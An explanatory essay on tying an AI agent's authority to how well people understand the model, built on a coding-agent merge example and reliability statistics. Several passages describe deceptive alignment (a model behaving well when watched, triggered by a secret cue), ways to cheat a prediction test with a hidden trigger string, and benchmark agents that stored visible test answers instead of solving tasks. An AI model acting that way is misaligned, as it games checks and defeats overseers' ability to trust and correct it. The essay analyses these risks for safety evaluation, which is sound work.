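# How much understanding of an AI model to require before giving it authority

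## What it would mean to require understanding

Companies now let AI systems do a good deal of work that no person checks step by step. A system's authority is what it may do without a person approving each action, including its permissions, its limits, the environment it works in and its right to delegate. Some AI safety proposals would tie this authority to how well people understand the model. Under such an understanding requirement, a developer or regulator withholds a level of authority until people have shown, to a stated degree, that they know why the model behaves as it does well enough to predict what it will do in untested cases.

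A software team might use a coding agent, an AI system that reads the team's code, writes changes and runs programs to check them. At present the agent proposes each change, and a human maintainer decides whether to merge it into the shared code. The team is deciding whether to let the agent merge its own changes overnight, with nobody watching.

Some companies already let AI approve some code changes without human review. Vercel, a web-hosting company, reports in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* that letting an agent review and merge changes cut its average wait for a merge from 29 hours to 10.9. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that has merged more than 331,000 changes. It relies on a predicted risk score, an AI reviewer's assessment of the change and, for some AI-written changes, a clean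 60-day record for the set of instructions that produced them. None of these criteria concerns why the model writes what it writes. RADAR's changes caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, though a lower rate is expected because the system selects low-risk changes. The open-source project PyTorch has adopted a similar approach, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also describe similar schemes, in which people still review the risky changes.

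The team can check whether the agent's changes pass the tests, but passing is limited evidence that a change is acceptable. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI agents, had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 AI-written changes and a set of human-written changes that the projects had already merged, without telling them which were which. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes. After correcting for this inconsistency, METR estimated that they would reject about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automated tests. Some rejections were about style, but in others the change broke something else or failed to fix the problem. The agents had one attempt each and no feedback, and the newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the figure probably overstates how often a current agent would fail.

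Another result is harder to explain by old models or missing feedback. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark of long programming tasks, gives agents one set of tests to work against and keeps another set hidden. Every model could pass all the visible tests on every task, but scores were lower on the hidden tests, which combine features the way real users would. Some agents had stored the answers to the visible tests in a lookup table instead of writing the program.

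Pass rates also hide how bad a failure is. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 79% of safety benchmarks reduce safety to pass or fail and ignore severity. Scored this way, a change that misnames a variable and a change that wipes the customer database each count as one failure. The team is deciding about changes the agent has not written yet, so it needs some reason to think its test results will hold for them.

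### The basic terms

The core of the agent is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. A large language model has billions of weights, while some of the small networks that engineers build for control systems have only thousands. A training program sets the weights automatically. It repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures its error (the "loss"), and nudges each weight in the direction that reduces the error. This is how a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further in the same general way, to follow instructions and carry out tasks. The model becomes an agent when developers give it access to tools, such as a file system, and let it choose its own sequence of actions.

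Engineers specify the training, but the training produces whatever computation happens to reduce the loss. They can access every weight and still have no idea why the agent made a particular edit.

Most safety testing is done without knowing how a model works internally. The typical approach, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, is behavioural evaluation, in which testers judge a model only by its outputs and actions. Interpretability researchers instead study the model's internal computations to explain what it does.

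Either kind of evidence can go into a safety case, a document that older industries such as nuclear power and aviation use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) takes its definition from a Ministry of Defence standard: roughly, a structured argument, with evidence behind it, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, break it into four components, and the merging decision shows what each is for:

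- The objectives say what "safe enough" means. Buhl and colleagues' own illustration, for a widely available model, is a chance below one in ten million per year of causing an event that kills a thousand people or more. The software team might settle for a limit on outages.
- The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives. The agent might be incapable of serious damage, or other safeguards might catch the damage in time, or the agent might be capable of it and reliably not do it.
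- The evidence supports the arguments: test results, attempts by hired attackers to break the safeguards, studies of the model's internals.
- The scope fixes the conditions under which all this holds, such as one codebase, no access to passwords, and this version of the model.

Reviewers start by assuming the system is unsafe, and the developer has to convince them otherwise. A safety case must therefore explain why the tests the system passed are enough, not just list them. A requirement to understand the model is in effect a requirement on that explanation.

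### Four things people call understanding

People use the word for at least four achievements, and it is quite possible to have one without the others.

The most modest form of understanding is being able to predict the agent's behaviour. A maintainer who has worked beside the agent for a year can often guess how it will handle a bug report. Even a good guess may rest only on familiarity, and then there is little reason to trust it once the work changes.

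Explaining the internal mechanism is more ambitious. Researchers would have to identify the computations that lead the agent to, for example, write a special case for a test it is failing. Such explanations are usually partial, which can make them misleading. Developers might know how several important parts of a model work without seeing what those parts do together over a long task.

Someone might also know which training data and rewards produced the model's habits. They could learn this, at least in principle, without tracing any computation inside the network.

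Requiring understanding could also mean requiring a proven bound on behaviour. Formal verification is mathematical proof that a network satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated range. Such a proof need not explain anything, since a computer may have found it by checking many cases. It also requires a property that someone can write down, and "merges only good changes" is not one. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a theoretical research group, do not expect to prove even that a network that simulates physics will treat objects as continuing to exist from one moment to the next. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, they hope to explain such a pattern in some weaker sense, but admit that they do not yet have an adequate notion of "explanation". AISI considers it unclear whether proof-based approaches can scale to the largest models.

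Requiring understanding of a model means requiring predictions of its behavior that are based on reasons, because those reasons might justify extending the predictions to untested cases. Knowledge of the model's mechanism or training counts toward understanding to the extent that it improves those predictions. A proof can substitute for understanding, but only in the cases it covers.

All four concern understanding the model, which is different from understanding the code it writes. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude now writes roughly 90% of the code of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and the team says nobody keeps a complete mental model of that code. Such a team could still know a lot about the model, and even reading every line might tell them nothing about why the model wrote it.

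### Hubinger's argument

In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argues for directly testing how well developers understand a model. He worries that a model might try to deceive its testers. Such a model would have picked up an unintended goal in training, and it would behave well under observation to protect that goal from correction. Researchers call this deceptive alignment.

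Hubinger's follow-up, *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), distinguishes capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do something if it tried, from alignment evaluations, which test whether it would try. His argument depends on how differently the two perform on a deceptive model.

Suppose the testers want to know whether the coding agent could break into a server. If it fails at first, they can fine-tune it on worked examples of break-ins. Whenever it fails on purpose, training adjusts its weights towards success. To keep failing, the model would have to manipulate its own training, which researchers call gradient hacking. Hubinger doesn't expect models to be able to do this until they are well beyond human ability, unless developers do something like giving a model access to its own weights.

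Now suppose the testers want to know whether the agent would sabotage code if it had the chance. An agent that is only pretending to have good intentions gives the same answers as one that has them. Those answers produce no error, so training doesn't remove the pretence. The testers also have no reliable answer key for good intentions to train against. A reader of the post summarized the problem by saying that fine-tuning heavily penalizes a model for acting incapable but not for acting aligned.

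Even the capability half has a gap when testers can recognise success at a task but cannot demonstrate it. They then have to use reinforcement learning, which rewards successes the model produces. If the model never produces one, they have nothing to reward, a problem Hubinger calls exploration hacking.

Disguising the test does not fix the alignment half either. Hubinger borrows an example from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, in which a model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. The model can check the factors with one multiplication, but the testers cannot produce them, so no test they write can contain the cue. Real models would presumably use a less exotic cue, but a cautious deceptive model could still assume it is being tested until it sees strong evidence otherwise.

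Hubinger concludes from this, in part, that if regulators relied on outside auditors who observe only behaviour, and passing the audit came to mean "safe", companies would have little reason to work on making models that are actually not deceptive. He would have evaluators examine the developer as well, asking whether it can say what sort of model it got and why. He would pair this with capability tests, so that the required level of understanding rises with the model's capability. Before anyone let an agent merge code alone, its developer would need to understand very little about it if it could barely fix a typo, but a great deal if it could hide a back door in a payment system.

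He wants to keep behavioural tests, which might catch the first deceptive model and give researchers something to study. In 2023 he also thought that researchers could rely mostly on capability tests for the time being, because the models of that year could not cause a catastrophe even if they tried. That judgement stops holding as models become more capable.

The asymmetry at the centre of the argument is hard to dispute, but how much it matters depends on how likely deceptive alignment is. Hubinger thinks it is quite likely, and others disagree. He replies that regulators should not entrench a testing method that works only if the doubters are right.

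### The missing measure

Hubinger said he did not know how a developer could prove that it understands a model, but he described what a good standard would look like. It should not favour any one method, because methods change and a standard tied to one will have trouble winning acceptance. An account of how training produced the model should count as much as an account of its circuits. The standard should demand enough understanding to catch the dangerous failures, and he doubted that anybody had yet understood any model that well. In comments under the post, he added that it should concern the worst case. A developer who understands a model on average, over a narrow set of inputs, is in the same position as one who has run behavioural tests.

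He considered three existing techniques and found each of them wanting.

Causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, tests a proposed explanation of a network's behaviour. The researcher specifies which internal parts matter for the behaviour and how, then replaces the activity in the other parts with activity from different inputs. The explanation passes if the behaviour survives. However, the explanation that every part matters also passes, because it leaves nothing to replace. A commenter replied that Redwood was experimenting with two repairs: penalising larger explanations, and having an adversary search for parts labelled irrelevant that do change the result. These repairs would rule out the trivial explanation, but the method would still favour some ways of understanding a model over others, and the researcher would still have to choose which inputs to run it on.

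In an auditing game, one team prepares models with known differences, for instance by planting a flaw, and another team tries to find the differences. Hubinger objects that this evaluates the investigators' tools across many models, not how well anyone understands the particular model up for approval. Success in such games would still be a reason to trust the tools.

Prediction is a natural but flawed test of understanding. People want to know how the model will behave later, but Hubinger saw no reason why skill at predicting ordinary outputs should transfer to the rare case that matters, which testers cannot stage. A developer could also forecast well without any understanding, by training a second, similar model and watching what it does.

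In the comments, he adds two ideas of his own. The first is to ask developers to remove a bad behaviour only by deleting training data, which would show that they know what the model learned from which data. Checking this would require retraining the model, which is hardly practical for a model near the limit of what anyone can afford to train. The second is to require developers to explain every failure after it happens. This standard is demanding but usable, as long as every failure is one that can be recovered from.

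One reader objected to the word "prove" because philosophers of science since Karl Popper have held that evidence can refute a theory but never prove it. That is fair, but a regulator could instead ask that an explanation survive serious attempts to refute it. Another reader raised a more serious problem. Findings without a theory are brittle, because nobody knows in which new settings they will hold. Theories do make predictions beyond the data, but in complex sciences those predictions regularly fail. A developer's explanation of its model is a theory in this sense, so requiring one does not remove the risk of being wrong about untested cases, though it does give reviewers specific claims to try to refute.

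### Turner's prediction test

A few months later, *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?* (2023), by the alignment researcher Alex Turner, proposed a test definite enough to write into a rule. A government supplies a range of new prompts, such as "In the year 2042, humans finally". The developers must predict, without running the model, the probability it will give to each likely next token. They may use other AI systems to help only if they can predict those systems to the same standard.

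Turner allowed for imperfect predictions by setting a fixed tolerance on the error in log-probability, averaged over the prompts. One way to write this is as a limit on the average of |log *p* − log *q*|, where *p* is the probability the model gives a token and *q* is the probability the developers predicted. Predicting 2% for a token that gets 4% is an error of log 2, or about 0.69, the same as predicting 20% for one that gets 40%.

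Turner thought that nobody could predict a model in such detail without understanding it. The test would also penalize unpredictability, and a developer could not get a new version approved just by calling it a small modification. If the change were small and well understood, the predictions would still be right. After a few hundred laborious predictions, a developer would be allowed to run the model millions of times. He admitted that the standard was extreme. Developers probably could not meet it without serious effort even for a two-layer model with 6.3 million weights, which was tiny by the standards of the day. He considered a looser version in which developers predict only which algorithm a model will write in a coding task, but judged it far too easy, so a team could not use it to meet his standard for approving a coding agent.

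Readers found ways to cheat on the test. For example, a developer could train a model to be dull and predictable unless a prompt begins with a secret string, much as Volkswagen built cars that met emissions limits only during tests. Turner conceded that this method concerned him. Another reader noted that developers who correctly predict harmful behaviour would pass. Turner agreed, and said he meant the test to establish only predictability.

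Hubinger raised the objection that persuaded Turner. A very capable model with a goal of its own might imitate web text because imitation serves that goal. Developers could then predict its behavior using only a good predictor of web text, and their forecasts would be excellent while the model kept pretending but worthless once it saw a chance to stop. Turner still suspected that exact probabilities reveal information about a network's internals. He also suggested a harder variant in which developers predict what the model does after researchers alter its internal activity, where statistics about web text would not help. But in June 2023 he struck out the claim that passing the test was sufficient for deployment and recommended it as one test among several.

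In March 2024 Turner stopped endorsing the proposal altogether, explaining that he no longer believed in deceptive alignment. His earlier edit matters more to anyone designing an understanding requirement, because in it he concedes a problem that any prediction test will have, which is that success on the cases testers can sample does not guarantee success on the case they cannot. People who agree with his later rejection of deceptive alignment have much less reason to want such a test, but they still have some. The *SpecBench* agents that stored test answers in a lookup table need not have had a hidden goal. Pressure to pass the visible tests is enough to explain what they did, and a maintainer would want to know when an agent is inclined to do that before letting it merge code alone.

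## Describing the authority to be granted

Before the software team can decide how well it must understand its agent, it has to write down what it would let the agent do. "Merge its own changes overnight" leaves most of that unspecified. The agent might merge into a test copy of the code or into the version customers use. It might start other agents to help it, and the permission might last one night or until someone revokes it. These details determine how much damage a mistake could do, and so how much the team needs to know about the model beforehand.

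### Five roles for the user

Researchers have proposed several scales of autonomy for agents. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes one that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted from the levels of driving automation. It runs from a system that does a single automated task to one that does every task without oversight. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) instead define each level by the role it leaves to the user. They illustrate all five levels with the same agent, tools and request. Designers therefore choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capabilities.

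- At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the work and calls on the agent for help. The agent suggests search queries, summarises a report on request and completes lines of code.
- At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it and keeps the data analysis, and they work in parallel. The user can take over the agent's part at any time.
- At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent plans and does the work, and asks which areas of the literature to explore further. The user can comment or pause the agent, but cannot take over.
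- At level 4 the user is an approver. The agent picks its own sources and datasets, and stops only when it needs something like a password or a sign-off on a consequential action.
- At level 5 the user is an observer. The agent delivers a finished report. The user can read its activity log and has an emergency off-switch, but no other control.

The software team's agent now works at about level 4, since it writes changes by itself and waits for a maintainer to approve them. Merging overnight would take it to level 5.

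The scale is useful because the team must state what people will still be doing, but an agent's level is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Feng and colleagues compare a level 5 agent that can earn money by itself with a level 4 agent that needs one approval to do the same. The risks are similar if the user will click "approve" regardless. They also ask how to keep users from approving requests without reviewing them, but leave the question open.

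### Why one scale is too coarse

An agent that runs all day without supervision but can only use a calculator ranks high on this scale. An agent that has a web browser and a command line but keeps checking in with its user ranks low, although it could do much more harm.

For this reason Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, use two scales. They keep the five user roles and add five levels of reach, from reasoning about supplied text, through read-only access to outside sources, to actions that are hard to undo, such as payments. One of their example agents scans new legislation around the clock and posts briefings, but cannot alter official records. Another can send formal notices and update a government database, but only when an official triggers each step. They consider both workable under strict regulation, and think an agent at the top of both scales faces the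 highest barriers. As people check less, they catch fewer mistakes, so the agent's reach has to shrink to what it can do reliably alone.

Even two scales leave out much of what a grant of authority specifies. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, lists eleven components, and the level of autonomy is only one of them. The others are the permitted actions, the resources they may affect, their scope, limits on value or risk, the right to delegate, required approvals, permitted environments, operating constraints, obligations and an expiry date.

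The authority an agent needs also depends on the stage of its work. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) points out that a coding agent needs different authority once it moves from running tests to pushing its changes to a shared server. The model and tools are the same, but its next action now affects other people, so authority granted for testing should not carry over by default.

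### Grants that cannot be ranked

With so many components, "more authority" needs a definition. In Shajari's version, grant B is at least as large as grant A, written A ⪯ B, if A is no more permissive than B in any dimension. It follows that B allows every request that A allows:

{requests A allows} ⊆ {requests B allows}

This is a partial order, meaning that for some pairs neither A ⪯ B nor B ⪯ A holds. The software team could easily produce such a pair:

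| | Night grant | Release grant |
|---|---|---|
| Where the agent may merge | Test copy only | Test copy and live product |
| Approval | None | A maintainer approves each merge |
| Limit | None | Five merges a day |
| Hours | Any | Working hours |
| Delegation | May start other agents | May not |
| Expiry | 30 days | 30 days |

The night grant and the release grant each allow a request that the other doesn't, so neither is larger. The night grant allows a merge into the test copy at 3 a.m. while everyone is asleep, and the release grant allows an approved fix to the live product at noon. The five-role scale would still rank the night grant higher, even though a bad merge into the live product could do far more harm.

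Two grants of authority are often hard to rank because each is looser than the other in some dimensions. If two grants differed in five dimensions and a coin toss decided which was looser in each, one of them would be looser in all five only one time in sixteen. Real grants are somewhat easier to rank, because a cautious team tends to tighten several limits together.

This means that the rule "more authority requires more understanding" settles only some cases. A night grant capped at ten merges is smaller than the one in the table, so it should never need more understanding. The rule doesn't settle whether the release grant needs more understanding than the night grant, so the team has to judge each on its own. Zhang and Zhang would let an agent's authority shrink freely but demand evidence for any change that enlarges it or can't be ranked as larger or smaller. That seems right, since a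 change that can't be ranked also allows something nobody has assessed.

### Sorting actions by what a mistake would cost

The partial order shows which grant is larger but not how dangerous either one is. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal, lists eleven characteristics of a task, two of which bear directly on danger. Criticality is how much the task matters and how severe the consequences of failure would be. Reversibility is how far people can undo the task's effects. Sending an email is less reversible than drafting one, because a draft can be deleted but a sent email can't reliably be recalled.

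For routine tasks that are reversible and not critical, they would give agents standing permissions. In a field like health care, they would grant access only when a task needs it and only until the task ends, with a person's approval where appropriate. They apply the same criteria of reversibility and criticality when a step fails. If its effects are reversible, the system may pass the work to another agent automatically. If the step is irreversible and critical, the system should stop or call a person. They would also allow an agent that delegates part of a task to pass on only the permissions that part needs, so that an attacker who compromises the second agent does not gain all of the first agent's permissions.

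Reversibility is easy to misjudge. Safin and Balta stress that it depends on the action, regardless of who approves it. A payment is no easier to recover because a manager signed it. Reversibility also depends on where the action takes place. *Separating Capability from Permission*, a framework from ExxonMobil (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), counts committing code to a repository as reversible, unlike sending control commands to a chemical process. That is reasonable for the team's test copy. But if the company automatically releases whatever reaches the main copy, the team could restore the old code in minutes without recovering the customer records that the new code deleted.

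Irreversible actions may be rare enough for strict rules on them to be practical. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify nearly a million individual tool uses by agents. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions. The study assessed each action separately, so it could miss a series of harmless-looking steps that together do lasting damage.

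A team can turn these criteria into a written policy. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into three tiers: those it may take without review, those it may only propose, and those it may never take, whatever its instructions.

Their main example is a system that coordinates hospital discharges. It may read the patient's chart and compare medication lists on its own. It may also flag discrepancies and draft discharge instructions, which then go to a clinician. It may never sign a discharge order, send instructions to the patient or change a standing medication order. The boundary between drafting and sending closely matches the one between reversible and irreversible actions. The policy also specifies when the system must stop, for instance when a gap in the chart data remains unresolved for two hours.

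Arora and colleagues' other example is a code-review agent that may read proposed changes and run automated checks on its own, and may post draft comments for developers to consider, but may never merge a change. They include this policy only as an illustration, since the agent fails their own preliminary test. It fails because the steps are predictable, the rules are explicit, read-only access is enough, and they expect little gain over simply prompting a model. A team should decide whether it needs an agent before deciding how much authority to give it.

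The software team wants to allow what this policy prohibits. It could still use the format, but it would have to move merging out of the prohibited tier openly and give a reason. Because the tiers sort only kinds of action, the team would have to add its limits on hours and number of merges separately. Arora and colleagues developed the format with advice from two experienced practitioners and have not yet tested it on real systems.

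### Capability, permission and justified authority

The question "what can the agent do?" can be understood in three ways. The agent's capability is what it could do with its model, tools and passwords. Its permission is what the current rules allow it to do. Its justified authority is what the available evidence supports letting it do.

Zheng and colleagues describe two ExxonMobil systems that are deliberately allowed to do less than they can. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It could do the whole job unsupervised, but a bad repair can corrupt other systems that use the data, so a person approves the consequential steps. The other helps engineers with about 20,000 field reports a year. It may only advise, partly because a wrong choice of equipment can't be undone once the equipment is down the well.

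Anthropic found a similar gap among its own users, who give models less autonomy than the models could handle. At ExxonMobil the gap is a safety measure, although Anthropic's term, "deployment overhang," makes such a gap sound like waste.

The agents in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) could send email, run commands and manage files, but could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond their abilities.

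Justified authority can change while capability and permission stay the same. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent whose evaluation assumed certain market conditions. If the market is severely disrupted, the evaluation no longer supports letting the agent trade alone, even though its model, strategy and passwords have not changed. A requirement to understand a model concerns justified authority, because knowing why the model behaves as it does can change what people have good reason to permit without changing what the model can do.

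### Authority that nobody decided to grant

Arora and colleagues complain that teams bury decisions about authority in prompts and tool settings instead of putting them in the system's written requirements. Prompts also influence what a model does without limiting what it can do. Shajari notes that a model told to act as a research analyst may still be able to compose a valid order to a broker. If the coding agent has a working password for the live product and only a sentence in its prompt keeps it out, the team has in practice given it access.

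Users also tend to give an agent more authority as they get used to it. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users were not necessarily being careless, since they also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. This suggests that many had switched from approving each step to watching the work.

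Other figures are harder to interpret as favorably. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. Many users have also written standing rules that allow any Python program to run, which amounts to allowing almost any command.

Anthropic then tested how much protection the approvals gave by replacing one permission request with a plainly dangerous command in a study with 1,053 paid testers. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier requests. They were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful, but they knew someone was evaluating them. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. A team that writes "a person approves every command" into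 its grant may be getting much less protection than it thinks.

In August 2026 Anthropic made this automatic check, called auto mode, the default on several plans. The change gives the agent more autonomy on the five-role scale, because the agent no longer asks before each action. But auto mode also sets aside the broadest standing rules and blocks the agent from sending a user's code or secrets to outside parties, which the user could have approved by hand under the old default. So the old and new defaults are another pair that cannot be ranked. Anthropic had evidence for the change, which probably made most users safer. Users who had never chosen a default got a notice in the product, and their agents began working under a different grant of authority.

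## How far a good record can go without understanding

The simplest argument for giving an agent more authority is that it has done the work for months and nothing has gone wrong. People who let Claude Code run unattended after hundreds of sessions are probably relying on a similar argument, and the software team could do the same with its coding agent. The strength of the argument depends on how bad a failure would be and how many tasks the agent has completed.

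### Severity sets the bar

Civil aviation has long set stricter requirements for failures that would do more harm. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sorts failures in the systems of large aircraft by their effects and limits how often each kind may happen.

| Severity | Typical effect | Upper limit per flight hour, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
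| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The last figure comes from dividing an overall limit among possible failures. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that engineers start with a limit of one accident per 10 million hours from all of an aircraft's systems combined. They assume that about 100 different failures could each cause a fatal accident, so they allow each one a hundredth of that rate. Even at this rate, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of a given one of these failures.

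The FAA requires more than a low calculated probability of failure. Even if a manufacturer calculates that probability as one in a billion, its design does not comply if experience shows that the failure can happen. With narrow exceptions, the FAA also prohibits designs in which a single fault could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the fault is.

The software team can use the same method with its own numbers. It might tolerate one outage in 10,000 merges, but want the permanent loss of customer records to be so unlikely that it never expects it to happen.

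### What a clean record supports

Suppose the agent has some fixed probability *p* of failing seriously on each task, and that one task has no influence on the next. The chance that it gets through *n* tasks without a serious failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A long clean record would be a surprise if *p* were large, so the record counts against large values of *p*. By convention, statisticians rule out any value that would have given the record less than a 5% chance. The largest value that survives satisfies

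(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, if an agent has completed 10,000 tasks without a serious failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. At 1,000 tasks a day, that rate would produce about two serious failures a week, so the team can't rule out that many from the agent's record alone.

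A bound of 0.0003 at 95% confidence means that if the failure rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%, as *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains. It does not mean that the rate is below 0.0003 with 95% probability. The bound is also not an estimate of the rate, which might be zero. Drug-safety staff use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is.

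A clean record also counts as evidence only if someone was looking for failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, tells them to ask how thoroughly and for how long a trial's investigators looked for harm before interpreting a count of zero. A back door in the team's code might go unnoticed for a year, so the agent's most recent merges can't yet be counted as clean in the formula.

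A team can also use the rule to work out how long a record it needs. To show that the agent causes an outage less than once in 10,000 merges, the team needs 30,000 merges without an outage, which takes about four years at 20 a night. If none of the 331,000 merges by Meta's RADAR had caused an incident, they could have supported a bound of about one incident in 110,000 merges.

A good agent can easily fail such a trial. Even if its true failure rate were a tenth of the limit, it would have about a 26% chance of failing at least once. A single failure only raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, but a team may be tempted to change something small and start counting again. An agent whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of a clean run on each attempt, but a 64% chance of at least one clean run in 20 attempts, so if the team reports only the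 last run, a clean result may be due to luck.

### Why testing runs out

Under the rule of three, supporting the aviation limit for major failures requires 300,000 flight hours without such a failure, which would take a single aircraft 34 years of flying day and night. Supporting the limit for catastrophic failures requires three billion hours, or about 340,000 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait over a million years, on average, to see it fail once. Butler and Finelli examined the obvious ways to shorten that wait and rejected them all for systems of this kind. Running 10,000 copies, for example, would cut it to 114 years, but flight computers are so expensive that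 testers can rarely afford more than ten.

AI agents are much easier to copy, and Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that testers can run fast. If a system receives one input a month in real use, and testers can try ten a second, they could reach the same standard in about 16 days. A coding agent that merges a few changes a night is slow in this sense. But testers also have to decide whether each output was right, and Butler and Finelli warn that this often takes much longer than producing it. METR, for example, had to rely on experienced maintainers for this. A shortage of trustworthy judgements is therefore more likely to limit the testing of a coding agent than a shortage of computing time.

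Another idea is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, a program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers removed one bug, and on fewer than 0.1% after they removed six. If that trend continued, the program would be good enough for flight control after 23 bugs had been removed, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. The faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so the remaining ones are harder to find and fixing them improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. They add that a repair can introduce a new fault worse than the old one, so a cautious tester would restart the count after every fix.

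Engineers could also build three versions of a program and let them vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion. With one run a second, the chance of a system failure in an hour is then about one in 100 million. Without independence, it could be as high as about one in 100. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption on 27 versions of one program, using a million inputs, and found far more joint failures than it would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard, so an input that defeats one version is more likely to defeat another. A team that has a second AI model review the first one's merges should expect the same problem. The reviewer will catch some mistakes, but the chance that both models fail will probably be higher than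 the product of their failure rates.

Engineers have not found a way to show that a system is ultra-reliable before it is used. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level but also acknowledges that testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems, and lets manufacturers rely instead on a disciplined development process, with more rigour where a failure would do more harm. Littlewood and Strigini argue that even if good practice did produce an ultra-reliable system, its builders would not know until it had been in use for a very long time.

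They recommend designing systems so that the software doesn't need to be that reliable. Under British nuclear guidance at the time, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so plant designers had to add separate protection. The software team can easily do something similar by keeping backups that the agent cannot reach. A merge that deletes customer records would then cause an outage, which the team can test for, instead of a permanent loss.

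### What prior knowledge adds

The calculations so far use only the test results. A Bayesian calculation starts from a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates that expresses what the assessor believed beforehand, and updates it on the results.

Littlewood and Strigini first try a prior meant to represent ignorance. After a clean run of length *t*₀, the probability of getting through a further period *t* without failure is then

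*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and about one chance in 1,000 of lasting a million. An assessor who concludes from the same 1,000 hours that it has an even chance of lasting a million must have started out confident in it. In the most favourable example, the assessor must already give it a 46% chance before the test starts, so nearly all of the confidence comes from the prior.

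A good history with similar products does not supply such a prior either. If a development method has worked ten times out of ten, and the assessor started out ignorant, the probability that it fails the next time is 1/12. That is far higher than one in a billion, and it assumes that the next product resembles the last ten.

Assessors can rarely justify a complete prior, but they may be able to defend a single statement, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the most pessimistic answer. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), an assessor who is already fairly confident in a self-driving car could use this method to reduce the required test miles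 to a feasible number.

A simplified calculation shows how much the prior matters. Suppose the team wants 95% confidence that its agent fails less than once in 10,000 tasks, and starts 90% sure that the agent practically never fails in this way. The pessimistic choice is to assign the other 10% to a failure rate just above the limit, because testing would probably reveal a much higher rate quickly. The team then needs about 7,500 clean tasks, instead of the 30,000 required by the rule of three. If it starts only 50% sure, it needs about 29,000, so a weak prior barely reduces the testing needed. If it starts 95% sure, it needs no tests, which is a reason to doubt that initial confidence.

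Understanding a model could justify a strong prior and a shorter trial if its training or internals gave researchers good reasons to think it lacks a certain kind of failure. But the prior needs a basis other than the hope that the agent works. At the aviation level, even a strong prior would shorten the trial too little to help, since a team that was 90% sure at the start would still need about 750 million failure-free hours.

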